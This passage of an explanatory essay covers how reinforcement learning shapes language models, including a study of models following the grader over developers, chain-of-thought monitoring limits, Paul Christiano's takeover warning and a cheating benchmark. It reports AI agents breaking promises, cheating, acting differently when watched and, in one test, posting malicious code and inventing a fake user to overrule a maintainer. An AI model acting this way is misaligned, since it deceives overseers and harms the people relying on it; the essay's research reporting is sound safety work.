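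Researchers know much less about what the trained network computes. In 2025, they found that training changes few of the stored weights and that adding fixed patterns to a base model's activations can recover part of the gain. By late 2026, they had linked some changes to features for formatting and arithmetic, mostly in models with one or two billion parameters. These findings don't explain how a large model solves a hard problem.

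The remaining kind of understanding is knowing what a model will be able to do after training. In March 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed checking whether the base model solves a problem at least once in eight attempts. Later experiments with invented tasks mostly supported this check, although it can miss very rare successes.

The effect of training on performance in other tasks is much harder to predict. The Berkeley team trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, which Google had already fine-tuned, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. On BoxNet, a set of puzzles, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%, although its coverage in mathematics mostly fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change in Qwen's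 coverage on CodeContests, a programming test.

The team explains such results as changes in which strategy a model chooses. In an idealised version of the training, the model keeps only the strategies that work on the most training problems, with more weight on problems similar to the new one. Call this set $S$, and let $M$ be the set of strategies that work on the new problem. If $\pi_0$ gives the base model's probabilities, the trained model picks a working strategy with probability

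$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(M)=\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

Suppose the base model chooses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and the training problems favour A and B equally. If only B works on the new problem, training raises the chance of choosing it from 30% to $0.3/0.8=37.5\%$. If only C works, training lowers the chance of choosing it from 20% to zero.

The formula accounts for both gains and losses without any new strategies. But it assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't show whether training adds any. In a separate analysis, 12.7% of the trained Qwen model's responses used a strategy missing from 16 base-model responses to the same question. That is weak evidence of new strategies, since a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 responses 44% of the time. To forecast with the formula, a developer would also have to know in advance which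 strategies each task needs.

### Where theory came first

Those who disagree can point out that the method had a basis in theory. Policy gradients are a mathematical result, and PPO grew out of theoretical work on how far one update can safely move a policy. But practice has sometimes differed greatly from the theory, as when DeepSeek used a very wide clipping range for R1.

DeepSeek also hypothesized that human-written reasoning limits what a model explores. *DeepSeek-R1* says the study demonstrates that supervised fine-tuning may hold a model back in this way, but DeepSeek reported no direct test.

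The paper's forecast has held up better. The paper predicted that reinforcement learning could solve any task that a verifier can effectively evaluate, "regardless of its complexity for humans", and that progress would be harder where reliable rewards are hard to build. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 fit the first part well, though reinforcement learning may be only partly responsible for them. The forecast did not include dates or particular abilities, but it shows that a rough idea of how a method works can help predict the general direction of progress.

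Analysis also led to working training recipes. Liu, Chen and colleagues combined their corrected algorithm with a suitable prompt format and reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B after only 27 hours of training on eight chips. The size of the gain is open to question because the model's starting score depended on the prompt format. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 0.0% on five mathematics tests with DeepSeek's prompt format and 38.2% with no format.

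Engineering has often advanced ahead of theory without disaster. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish his theory of the efficiency of such engines until 1824. Without that theory, people could still inspect an engine and test its boiler. Deploying language models before explaining them is riskier because, unlike engines, they sometimes behave differently when they are being watched.

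### Forecasting abilities before training

A developer may want to know before a training run whether it will make a model good at, for example, breaking into computer systems. A curve of average mathematics scores is little help in predicting this, and the Berkeley results show that two models can respond to the same training in opposite ways. For now, the practical option is to test saved versions of the model throughout the run, including on tasks the training doesn't cover.

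The dispute over sharpening affects how well developers can check for dangerous abilities before training. If training only sharpened what the base model can already do, a developer could look for those abilities by sampling the base model many times. A search that finds nothing is much less reassuring if training can also combine known skills into something the base model almost never does. Sharpening alone can still make a model far more dangerous, for example by raising its success rate on an attack from one in a thousand attempts to one in two.

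### Knowing what a reward will teach

A reward doesn't fully determine what a model learns to pursue. Suppose one model does what its developers intend and another does whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two act identically and get the same reward in training.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests whether a model follows the grader or its developers by changing what it believes each of them wants. The researchers fine-tune two copies of the model on invented documents. The first copy learns that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the second learns the reverse. Each copy then has to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task. The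 first copy will break the promise more often than the second if the model follows the grader, and less often if it follows its developers.

The team applied this to saved versions of o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training:

| Version | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
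| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

In 14 programming evaluations, the models also increasingly sided with the grader on trivial style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Their sensitivity to users' and developers' preferences changed much less when the grader was not involved. The trend varied between evaluations, and because the run had no safety training, the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But they suggest that more training on correct results can make a model more responsive to the grader's preferences, even though nobody had made that part of the reward.

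OpenAI helped publish this measurement in July 2026, 15 months after it released o3. The method also needs a model that has already been trained, so it can detect what a model has learned from a reward but can't predict it. Some general findings exist for learned reward models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, reports that a larger reward model is harder to exploit, that enlarging the model being trained doesn't help, and that a KL penalty does no more than stopping training early would.

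### Judging a model by its reasoning

Reading the chain of thought is a simpler way to find out what a model is pursuing, but the text can be incomplete. Incriminating reasoning is good evidence of a problem, but its absence is only weak evidence that there is none. In Højmark's tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of cases but took an action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions came without any mention of the grader. Models can also recognise such a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the choice between user and grader as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer.

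In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, the AI safety writer Yudkowsky (2026) argues more broadly that the part of a model that talks to the user and apologises for its mistakes does not seem to control the part that writes code or prose. He compares the talking part to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who apparently believed his own reassurances and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. The argument rests on his impressions of two models from August 2026, and an analogy can't show how a network is organised. But if he is right, a model's answer about its intentions could be sincere and still useless.

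### Christiano's warning and a reply

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, drew a much more alarming conclusion at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on November 9, 2026. In *'Sock puppets'*, a Forbes Australia report, Field (2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", by which he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and humans can no longer stop them.

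Christiano argues that training rewards a model for satisfying the grader, which is not the same as helping people, and that more capable models are learning to exploit the difference. His example is a Claude agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. It posted malicious code on GitHub and, when a human maintainer stood in the way, created a fake user to argue that the code was acceptable. He also warns that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly (Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

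Christiano says he has no quantitative model of the risk and that any number is a subjective opinion. His numbers have changed. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), citing Gizmodo, reports that in September he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In an interview a week after the lecture (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026), he said the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Research on reasoning models supports the claim that training can teach models to follow the grader, but it doesn't show that such models would try to take control or that they would succeed.

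Newer models offer some evidence that cheating is not an inevitable result of capability. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan that records how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. Models from several other developers cheated at least 10% of the time. Two of the most capable models were among those that cheated least.

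Christiano's point about cleverer cheating limits this reply, because a benchmark counts only the cheating it detects. Also, if the 0.8% rate held in ordinary work, a thousand agents with ten chances each to cheat per day would still cheat about 80 times a day. Gray Swan itself recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero.

The two sides may disagree more about later models than about present ones. Christiano accepts that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligent system. The low cheating rates can't settle the disagreement about later models, because they come from models that people can still test.

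In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, from October, Christiano predicts that large parts of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for humans to follow, so people will have to rely on AI to check other AI. That could lengthen the delay between a new method and its explanation. But AI could also shorten it by running experiments that researchers have not yet published, such as a comparison of R1-Zero with its base model over thousands of attempts per problem.
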